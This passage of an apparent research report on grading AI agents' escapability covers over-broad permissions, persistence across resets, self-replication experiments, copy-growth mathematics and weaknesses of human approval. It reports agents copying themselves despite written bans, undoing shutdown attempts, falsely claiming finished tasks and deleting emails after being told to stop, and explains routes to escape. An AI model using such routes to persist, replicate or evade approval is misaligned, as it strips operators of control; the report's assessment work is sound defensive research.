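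All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result measures only how reliably one trick worked once an employee had fallen for it, not how often employees would fall for it or how often a different prompt would succeed. For a grade that assumes an attempt, though, success in 24 of 25 runs is close to certainty.

Anthropic's defences inside the model, which include training and filters for suspicious requests, depend heavily on what the user seems to want. In this case the user had supplied the instruction, so the filters had nothing suspicious to catch, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would also have complied. Its models do far better on a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into what the model reads. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts, and in 5 to 6 per cent of cases after 100 attempts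 that adapted to its responses. These scores are weak evidence about a deployment whose own user has been deceived.

Limits in the environment would have held because they do not depend on anyone's intentions. A network rule blocks an upload to an unapproved address whether or not the request is honest, and a file restriction stops the agent from reading the credentials. An assessor might rank the file restriction higher, because the agent cannot send credentials it never sees, while the network rule fails if the attacker can collect data at an approved address, as happened with Cowork. Claude Code's standard sandbox lets the agent read files, so it does not provide this stronger limit by itself. Cowork does, because it keeps the credentials outside its virtual machine. Its session token can also be cancelled without disabling the user's own credentials.

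Even security specialists can lose track of what their agents can read. When staff later shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What governments ask for

In May 2026 the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and partners, 2026). The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

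The main example is a hypothetical purchasing agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviews its permissions only once, at launch, and other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The logs look normal because every action came from an approved account.

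The guidance recommends replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed, and checking permission at every request instead of once at start-up. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. If one agent delegates authority to another, the grant should expire at a set time and be recorded.

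ASD's ACSC and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted register, which operators regularly compare with the agents actually running. They would deny access to any agent or key missing from the register. Separate keys matter for escapability because, if ten agents share a key, operators may not be able to tell which one used it, and cancelling it stops all ten. The Hugging Face incident of 2026 involved both shared credentials and publicly exposed ones.

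The guidance sets no thresholds for how narrow permissions or how short credential lifetimes should be, but an assessor could turn much of it into yes-or-no checks, such as whether any agent uses a shared key.

### Inspection from inside the company

Outsiders can't make most of these checks, because permissions and credentials are in a company's internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes giving independent assessors access similar to an employee's, usually on the company's premises. The proposal covers agents that AI developers use inside their own companies, where the strongest models often work with the fewest restrictions.

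The assessors would ask whether each agent's access fits its task and whether the agent could obtain more. They would compare the access settings with records of which systems and data agents can reach. They would also review the rules that allow or block individual actions, and the history of who requested and approved each increase in access.

Assessors would examine computing power separately, because an agent with unauthorised access to it could keep running, or expand, without anyone knowing. They would test whether agents can get computing resources that nobody granted them and check how the company tracks usage. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR finding that developers differ in how thoroughly they track usage.

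Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because permissions change too often for occasional visits to keep up. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded assessors, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial in which such assessors had examined security controls and permissions. METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 tested the monitoring of agents. Companies may also hesitate to show outsiders their access controls, because that information would help an intruder.

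### How often agents have or use too much

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 68,312 publicly available skills and confirmed that 6,590, or 9.6 per cent, took actions beyond what a user's request justified. They counted an action as excessive if the request did not authorise it or the task still succeeded without it. One skill for tracking focused work hours also collected network settings and command history and sent them to an outside recipient.

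*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose tools with more privileges than a task needs. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could do the job. The lower-privilege tools gave temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Six of the 11 models turned to a higher-privilege tool too early in over 30 per cent of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

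Errors made agents more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Agents can also collect new permissions as they work. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports that agents operating phones systematically granted excessive permissions in ordinary pop-up dialogs, with no attacker involved.

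Telling the model about privileges helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models with a privilege label on every tool (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, October 2026). The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to half, whereas irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce it. Adding an instruction to prefer low privileges worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent.

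These choices are evidence of what a model tends to do, but a deployment grade should count every tool the model has, because a model trying to get out will presumably use the strongest one, however modest its usual habits. The survey of skills is more relevant to a grade, but it covers only public add-ons. None of these studies measures how many unnecessary permissions companies' own agents have.

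### The case for broad access

The obvious objection to limiting permissions is that an agent with few of them is not much use. Nobody can predict everything a long task will require, and an agent that stops to ask for each permission saves its owner little time. Anthropic says that by May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. This access made its developers more productive.

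Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, put figures on the trade-off. He used tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission, weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk, for a total of 31. He then compared an agent that always holds everything with one limited to its department's permissions, and with one that also gets only what a small language model predicts the task will need. On 100 test tasks, the results were:

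| Access | Average risk weight left | Reduction | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, always | 31.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Limited by department | 22.4 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Limited by department and task | 4.9 | 84.4% | 23% |

Limiting permissions by task removes most of the exposure, whereas limiting them by department, as many companies do for their staff, leaves most of it. But with limits by task, almost a quarter of tasks need somebody to step in. This is a serious drawback, and Noyan's system missed his own standard for practical use, which allowed fewer than 10 per cent of tasks to lack a permission.

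The 84.4 per cent figure also somewhat overstates the system's performance. It counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100. It also adds up permissions individually, ignoring what each might lead to. In the four-account example, the read-only token might get the lowest weight even though it leads to the administrator. Because the predictor reads the task description, an attacker who can alter it can obtain more access.

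Noyan traced 34 per cent of the remaining excess risk to a single overly broad permission, which allowed access to both harmless and sensitive records in the database. Using a separate permission for each kind of record might reduce both the risk and the number of blocked tasks, though he did not test this.

Another compromise is to limit how long an agent holds a permission. An agent that needs an administrator's permission for ten minutes a day, and holds it only for those minutes, has it for 0.7 per cent of the time it would under a permanent grant. This greatly reduces the danger from theft or a stray mistake. It does less against an agent that is deliberately looking for a way out, because such an agent can wait for the ten minutes, and what it can do then depends on the permission's scope.

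## Surviving shutdown and copying to other machines

An agent waiting for a useful permission has to be able to act when the permission arrives, but it doesn't have to keep running until then. It could leave a note for its next session, schedule a job, or set up a copy on another machine. Ending the original session wouldn't remove any of these. The note and the job are forms of persistence, and the copy is replication.

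### What survives a reset

A language model retains nothing from one run to the next. Each time an agent starts, its software rebuilds the context from a summary of earlier work and whatever the agent saved. An idle agent may therefore have no running program to stop, yet still resume its plans later.

| What stays behind | How it takes effect later | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Files and saved memory | The agent reads them when it next starts | The operator, after finding every copy |
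| A scheduled job | It starts the agent again without a person's request | Whoever runs the scheduling service |
| An account or key | It gives a later session the same access | The service that issued it |
| A rented machine | It goes on running programs | The account holder or the cloud company |
| A note in a shared store | Other agents or people read it and act on it | The owner of the store |

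Takashita counted these channels in his inventory of a coding agent's 143 tools. Six of the ten effects he tracked would outlast a complete reset of the agent's context: saving changes to a code repository, changing an outside service, publishing something, sending a message, scheduling a future run, and starting another agent. Of the 143 tools, 66 had at least one of these six effects. Only a scheduled run starts the same agent again. The other channels leave a record or a second agent, which may or may not matter later.

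Removing the six tools that Takashita classed as reaching the network would close none of the six channels, even though cutting the network is many operators' first idea for containing an agent. This result doesn't cover physically disconnecting the machine. Sending a message presumably uses a connection, so disconnecting everything would stop new messages, but a job that the agent had already scheduled on someone else's server would still run.

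The count of six has the same limits as the rest of the inventory, and nobody performed a reset to check it. Takashita also points out that the agent does its useful work through the same six channels, so an operator can't simply close them all.

Even finding what an agent has saved can be hard. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which updates a 2025 risk report by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, describes a 48-hour experiment with agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free framework for personal assistants, and kept what they learned in six forms: their current context, new text files, logs, and changes to program code, their skill files, and the file that holds their core instructions. An operator who cleared only the folder labelled "memory" would miss most of these.

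Saved material can also change how an agent behaves while the model stays the same. In another test from that report, researchers gave 11 models records of past jobs and then a new request. In customer service cases, the models behaved unsafely at most 10 per cent of the time without the records. With the records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never behaved unsafely, but the other ten models did so in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, for instance by offering unauthorised refunds because the records linked refunds to good ratings.

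The changes can also be improvements. When four models ran with core instructions that one of the Moltbook agents had rewritten, they fell for hidden malicious instructions 3 to 20 percentage points less often than before. The forum happened to contain a lot of discussion about security. The changes still make grading difficult, because the operator can't assume a restart returns the agent to the state somebody tested.

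### Three things that can be copied

Copying an AI system can mean copying the model's weights, the agent software that calls a model hosted elsewhere, or instructions that steer other agents.

A model cannot normally read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains, but an agent with access to the file system could copy the file that holds them. The agent can often reach that file when a company runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines, but not when a customer uses Claude or GPT over the internet. The copy also needs a machine with enough disk space and a suitable GPU, the kind of processor that runs large models. Once the copy is running, it doesn't depend on anyone's service, so only the people who control each machine can stop it.

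Large models take longer to copy, which gives a defender some time. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, worked with an open model of about 119 gigabytes. Sending it takes around 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but more than 26 hours if the operator limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. Such a limit protects only secret weights. In some trials, the agent worked out that the model was publicly available and had the new machine download it from Hugging Face instead.

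The agent software is much smaller than the model, and a copy of it can run on an ordinary computer, but it needs a working account with the company that hosts the model. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, mainly tested open models for this reason. If a provider shut down the server of a hosted model, the original agent and all its copies would stop together. In practice, a provider could also cancel the one key they share if somebody noticed it was being misused.

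Instructions can spread without a machine of their own if other agents read them, act on them and pass them on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes an earlier demonstration by Cohen and colleagues, in which text spread between AI email assistants because each assistant that retrieved it forwarded it in a new message. The operators of the receiving agents can stop the spread by filtering what their agents read or restricting what they send, but the operator of the first agent can do little once that agent has sent the text.

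In the experiments by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 couldn't copy their own weights, so they installed an open model and its agent software on the new machine. A grade should probably count this even though the new agent isn't a copy of the system that installed it, because the original system's operators would still have an unauthorised agent running somewhere they don't control.

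### RepliBench and its later results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the skills that replication requires one at a time. Its 2025 benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families across four domains. According to AISI's summary, the researchers broke the replication process into pieces small enough to test, mostly with simulated versions of outside services. They reported results for five leading models.

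| Domain | Example of a task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security of varying strength | Success against simple protection, difficulty with more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider | Good at renting machines and sending cryptocurrency, but failed identity checks |
| Replicating onto other machines | Set up a copy that can then set up another | Difficulty, despite success at some parts |
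| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Difficulty setting up anything robust and lasting |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when the researchers used only the hardest version of each task. The score is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model can reach a pass@10 of 50 per cent by succeeding in only about 6.7 per cent of them. That may be enough for an agent that can fail unnoticed and try again, but not for one that gets a single chance before somebody notices.

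AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60 per cent. Models still did best at obtaining money and computing power, and still had trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

AISI warns that the tasks are simplified versions of real actions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try without being prompted. The models tested are now old, so an assessor could reasonably treat the 2025 figures as a minimum for what current models can do.

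### From the parts to the whole chain

A system that replicates in the real world has to complete every step, in order, without being stopped. If S₁ to Sₙ are the steps, then

P(whole chain) = P(S₁) × P(S₂, given S₁) × … × P(Sₙ, given all the earlier steps)

An agent with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four steps has a 13 per cent chance of completing all four. With ten steps at 90 per cent each, the chance is 35 per cent. This calculation needs the success rate for each step after the agent has completed all the earlier ones, which a test that starts every task afresh doesn't measure.

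In tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target machine in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse the task, but only six of those runs ended with a working copy. Most of the others failed near the end, after the new model server had started. Many of the open models' late failures happened because the agent ran out of context or the file transfer timed out. Testing break-ins and file copying separately might have missed both problems.

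This gap can also close fast. Opus 4.6, released three months after Opus 4.5, produced a working copy in 29 of 36 runs. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), both at Anthropic, found something similar among small models. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* studied whether a model could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version of the whole process. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would do the same by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

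Failing a component test is more informative than passing one, at least in theory. AISI argues that a model that can't do all of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own. This is a good argument when three conditions hold.

First, the step has to be one that the agent can't avoid. A model that fails identity checks can't open a cloud account in the ordinary way, but it doesn't need to if the operator has already given it one, as in the earlier Managed Agents example. A failed test of this kind is evidence about the model, but the deployment may supply what the model lacks.

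These tests also measure a model's ability only if it tries. AISI saw some models claim to have finished tasks when they had done nothing, and others refuse to continue after noticing that their surroundings were simulated. Such results, like GPT-5.2's container score, partly measure willingness.

Finally, the result has to be recent. AISI expected scores on identity checks to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since its tests.

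### Experiments with whole copies

Other researchers have tested complete replication, and in each case they made it practical by removing some of the obstacles.

In the first of these studies, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open models a command line and told each to replicate itself on the machine where it was already running. The working folder contained the model's weights and the agent's software. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama 3.1-70B in five of ten. In one failed trial, the agent identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down its own model server, which ended the run. The researchers also reported a case of an agent copying itself to avoid shutdown, but they had added code that warned it of the shutdown and ordered it to replicate first.

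The agents in that study never had to leave their machine. In 2025 Pan and colleagues moved the target to a second container on the same physical server. They supplied a GPU and the passkey that opened the container, but the agent had to identify and install some of the necessary software. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two each succeeded in seven. One success came from a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer. These results show that by early 2025 ordinary open models could install a copy if somebody else had arranged access to the machine.

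Air and colleagues at Palisade Research removed this help, so their agents had to break into the target themselves. The researchers made that easy by giving each target one simple flaw, no defensive software, login details stored where the agent could find them, and GPUs large enough for the model. They gave the agents the target's address and an explicit order to replicate. The open model Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 33 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 19 per cent. The larger model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in about 7 per cent of all runs.

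They then tested whether the copies could make further copies. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third, against different targets. Multiplying these rates gives an agent with one attempt at each stage about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all three. Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three copies, across four machines in Canada, the US, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes and with no human help after the first prompt. This demonstration proves that such a chain is possible but doesn't provide a success rate.

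*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by the Shanghai researchers, tests whether agents copy themselves when nobody has told them to. Each agent managed an online service, which was the agent's own software, on a computing cluster (a group of machines managed together), and had permission to change how many copies were running. When demand rose, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added copies in all ten trials. Only Qwen made more copies than the job required, and it did so every time, a difference that a plain success rate would not show. In a variation, the instructions forbade the agents from using cluster resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then added copies in 20 per cent of trials instead of 90, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did so in every trial, which suggests that a written ban is a poor substitute for a quota that the cluster enforces.

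*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* made the test harder by having an automatic process keep shutting copies down. The agents had orders to keep the service available, and the only lasting solution was to create a separate service that the process did not target. Of 21 models and settings, 18 added copies at least once, mostly to the service that was already being cut back. Only seven ever created a separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded most often, in 70 per cent of trials.

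The report calls this an escape from termination, which is rather strong. The agents had permission to create services, the new copy served their assigned task, and it stayed in the same cluster, where an administrator could delete it. The result does show that an agent with a legitimate reason to stay available and permission to start new services may undo an attempt to scale it down. Operators should make sure that a shutdown order also removes the agent's permission to start anything new.

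*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes the experiment that came closest to uncontrolled spread. It consisted of 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. Starting from one machine, the agent had to find the others, break into them and install itself. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and left working copies on 20.4 of them. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

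Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and all of them could reach one another. There was no antivirus or monitoring software. After the agent repeatedly made errors in setting itself up, the researchers gave it special tools for copying. With these tools, it installed itself on 88 per cent of the machines it controlled. All the copies in the main runs shared one pool of GPUs to save hardware, so those runs didn't test whether a copy could set up its own model. In a separate test of that step, 22 of 32 attempts succeeded.

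Most copies in this design were only partly independent. Five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, and copies on the other 28 had to send their requests to a model running elsewhere. If one GPU machine went down, the requests moved to another, so defenders would have to find every GPU machine.

| Study | Finding a machine | Getting access | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Not needed | Not needed | None |
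| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Supplied | Passkey supplied | None |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Supplied | Permission supplied | An automatic process that cut back the service |
| Air and colleagues | Address supplied | Agent broke in through a planted flaw | None |
| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* | Agent searched a small network | Agent broke in through planted flaws | None |

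In all five studies, the agent had access to the files or software image it needed to copy itself, and it never had to pay for a machine or hide from people looking for it. The evidence is therefore strongest for an open model with a command line and access to a second machine with a suitable GPU. An assessor should assume that a current model in that position can copy itself. The experiments provide very little evidence about whether a closed model's weights could get out of the provider's guarded servers.

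### When a line of copies grows

An operator can deal with one unauthorised copy by deleting it, but the problem is much worse if copies multiply faster than people can remove them. This kind of growth can be modelled as a branching process, which Francis Galton and Henry Watson developed in the nineteenth century to study how family names die out.

The key quantity is the average number of successful copies that each copy makes before somebody stops it. If a copy makes r copies an hour and runs for L hours, then

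m = r × L

If m is 1 or less, the line is certain to die out eventually, apart from the trivial case where every copy makes exactly one more. If m is above 1, the line may grow without limit, but it may also die out early through bad luck. To calculate the chance of extinction, q, note that a line dies out only if every direct copy of the first system starts a line that dies out. If there are k direct copies, the chance of this is qᵏ. When the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events that happen at a steady rate, averaging over k gives

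q = e^(−m(1 − q))

where q is the smallest solution between 0 and 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a copy makes 0.02 successful copies an hour, or one every 50 hours.

| Time before somebody stops a copy | Mean number of further copies (m) | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.48 | Certain |
| 50 hours | 1.00 | Certain, but perhaps slowly |
| 72 hours | 1.44 | About 46% |
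| 10 days | 4.80 | Under 1% |

At 24 hours, the average line contains only about 1.9 systems, including the first. At 72 hours, a line that survives its early stages would double roughly every 64 hours. The last row is included because Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that put the median time for an organisation to detect an intruder at 10 days. The agent is equally capable in all four rows, which differ only in how quickly people respond.

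Survival is also more likely when more copies get out. If five copies get out independently in the 72-hour case, the chance that all five lines die out is 0.46 to the fifth power, or about 2 per cent.

The calculation assumes that every copy makes new ones at the same steady rate and runs for the same time, that copies don't affect one another, and that there are always more machines to take over. None of these assumptions is quite realistic. If the running time instead follows an exponential distribution with an average of 72 hours, m is still 1.44, but the chance of extinction rises from 46 to 69 per cent because many copies are stopped before they have made any others. The threshold of 1 doesn't change, so m is a more dependable measure than q.

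Copying can also slow as an agent runs out of easy targets, as it did in the worm study. Success rates fell in the chain experiment, which suggests that later copies may be less successful than the first, although the targets there also differed.

The assumption that copies are independent matters most to an operator, because whether it holds depends on what the agent copied. Copies that carry their own weights have to be found one by one. Zhou and Freeman expect that a system spreading across household devices would be hard to shut down because it has no central off switch, though it might take days to double. Copies that call a hosted model through a shared key can all fail at once, so even a line of copies with m well above 1 could end in an afternoon.

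Takashita applies the same mathematics to agents that start other agents within one system. If each agent makes b requests to start another, and the operator's software approves each with probability p, then m = b × p, and the population stays limited only while p is below 1/b. With eight requests per agent, the threshold is an approval rate of 12.5 per cent. At 13.8 per cent, about a fifth of his simulated populations grew to 100,000 agents, even though the software refused most requests.

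He concludes that refusing requests is unnecessary below the threshold and not enough above it. This goes too far, because an operator gets below the threshold by refusing more requests. His other suggestion, a fixed limit on the total number of agent runs, is more useful. It stops the growth whatever the approval rate is, and an assessor can check in a minute whether such a limit exists. The limit works only inside the operator's own system, because a copy on someone else's machine isn't subject to it.

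Nobody has a good estimate of r under real conditions for copies outside the system. The experiments removed too many obstacles to provide one, and 0.02 is only an example. L is easier to estimate because an operator can run a drill. One person could start a few harmless jobs in places where an agent might leave a copy, such as a rented machine or a scheduling service, and measure how long the rest of the team takes to find and stop them all. If the last job is stopped after six days (144 hours), m reaches 1 when a copy can make about one successful copy every six days.

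## How much the system depends on people

A shutdown drill tests people as well as software, because someone has to notice a stray job, decide to cancel it and know how. People and an AI system can depend on each other in three ways, only two of which help with control.

A system can depend on people for approval and for upkeep. Approval means it cannot take certain actions until a person agrees. Upkeep means it needs people to supply money, a legal identity, computing power and repairs. People can also depend on the system, and reliance means they need it so much that stopping it would seriously harm them.

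Requiring human approval makes escape harder if a person can recognise and refuse the step that would let the system out. Depending on people for upkeep limits how long an escape can last, because a system that cannot pay for a server will eventually lose it. People's reliance on the system makes escape easier by weakening both safeguards. People who need the work finished by the evening approve requests quickly, and a company that would lose a day's sales by closing an agent's account will hesitate to close it. An assessor who recorded only that "people are closely involved" would not distinguish the safeguards from the reliance that weakens them.

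### What approvals measure

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. It then added the process sandbox, where the agent rarely needs to ask, and the number of requests fell by 84 per cent.

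A user who approves 93 per cent of an agent's requests may be providing excellent oversight or almost none. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. One user refuses 70 at random and catches, on average, 0.7 of the harmful ones. Another reads every request and refuses all 10 harmful ones, along with 60 harmless ones out of caution. Both have approved 93 per cent. The operator could measure what share of harmful requests each user refuses by mixing in a few test requests that clearly deserve refusal but would do no harm if approved.

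The number of permission prompts is also a poor measure of supervision. The sandbox removed most of Claude Code's prompts, which would count as a large loss of supervision, but it also put a firm limit on what the agent could do without asking.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured refusals directly by having 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Their tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were excessive, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to rule on every action approved 94.1 per cent of the required ones and 40.3 per cent of the excessive ones. Their overall approval rate, about 73 per cent, would not show how many excessive actions they approved.

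Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't call for but many travellers might welcome. Without that action, the approval rate for excessive actions falls to 32 per cent. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the rest, because there were only 18 prompts and the study took about 11 minutes.

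Another group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw fewer prompts but blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group that decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for most of their rules and then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Participants in every group reported a high level of control, so a user survey wouldn't have revealed the difference. The study put no real money or data at risk, and none of the actions was an attempt to escape, so the percentages may not apply to professional operators.

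Approval prompts often show a command but not what it will do. Approving a request to run a script, for example, permits whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of them the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

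Asking more often can even make a deployment less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a filter that refers five of a coding agent's actions to a human reviewer each day with one that refers 500, and argues that the busier filter gives the worse outcome. The chance of stopping a harmful action is

P(stopped) = P(filter refers it) × P(reviewer refuses it, once referred)

In a hypothetical example, a selective filter might refer 70 per cent of harmful actions to an alert reviewer who refuses 90 per cent of them, which stops 63 per cent overall. A filter that refers 99 per cent to an exhausted reviewer who refuses 20 per cent would stop only about 20 per cent.

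Anthropic's response to fatigue is "auto mode", in which a second model approves the safer commands. It blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands but misses about 17 per cent of "overeager" actions. An overeager model is still working on its assigned task, so the miss rate could differ for a model that is working to escape its controls.

Instructing the model to ask for approval is also not enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Even an enforced refusal may not stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and a user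 who clicks carelessly can approve running a command without it. Anthropic's original design for Cowork had no component that could grant such an exception.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers graded automation by how much it leaves to people long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. For agents, ARC adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

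Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user. They treat this as the developer's choice, separate from capability, because even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. They name each level of autonomy after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
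| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Full control of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Taking over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Pausing it or requesting changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent | Granting or refusing consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | An emergency off-switch |

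In this scheme the "user" can be another AI agent, so a level 4 agent might have no person approving anything. The difference between levels can also be small in practice. For example, Feng and colleagues consider the risks similar for an agent that earns money by itself and one that earns it after a simple approval.

One proposed way to find an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". Testers run the agent without help, then add user involvement step by step until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. For escapability, this minimum is more informative than how much the agent usually consults people, because a model trying to escape would presumably skip any consultation it didn't need.

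In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected agents' code instead of running the agents, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of running them. They rated ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for agents, on five attributes: the actions available, the environment, how freely agents can interact, when agents consult a person, and how well people can observe them. Each attribute had three levels. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for consulting a person, which means that their agents never did so.

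Three raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But kappa was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or other frameworks. This low agreement is a serious weakness for a deployment grade, which depends heavily on what the agent can do. Raters also can't tell from code whether a person reads a prompt before approving it.

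Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use agents. In Claude Code, a typical turn lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. By January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes about three months earlier. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

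Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, and it argues that regulators should not require approval of every action. Anthropic seems right about approvals, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were watching for an escape. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

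The same research covered other companies' agents that use Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of their tool calls. This figure is an upper bound because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for complex ones.

These methods can put the same product at different levels, and none of them measures how quickly someone could stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for stop controls in the public documents of 30 prominent agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The index didn't test the controls, so some of the documented ones may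 not work, and some agents may have undocumented stop controls.

An agent can be highly autonomous and still easy to stop. For example, an agent might tidy a copy of a database every night while its owner is asleep, running in a sealed container with no accounts and no network connection. It is at level 5, but closing the container ends it. A purchasing assistant that asks a manager before every step has much less autonomy. But if the manager has approved nine supplier accounts, dozens of standing orders and several scheduled jobs over a year, ending the assistant's session would leave all of them in place.

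### Whether an agent could support itself

An agent that has left its operators' control still needs a machine to run on, and usually somebody has to pay for it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence from human support. At level 1 a sponsor provides the accounts, computing power and means of payment, so the sponsor can end the agent by shutting down its process or revoking its credentials. A level 2 agent controls its own money and expects to cover its costs:

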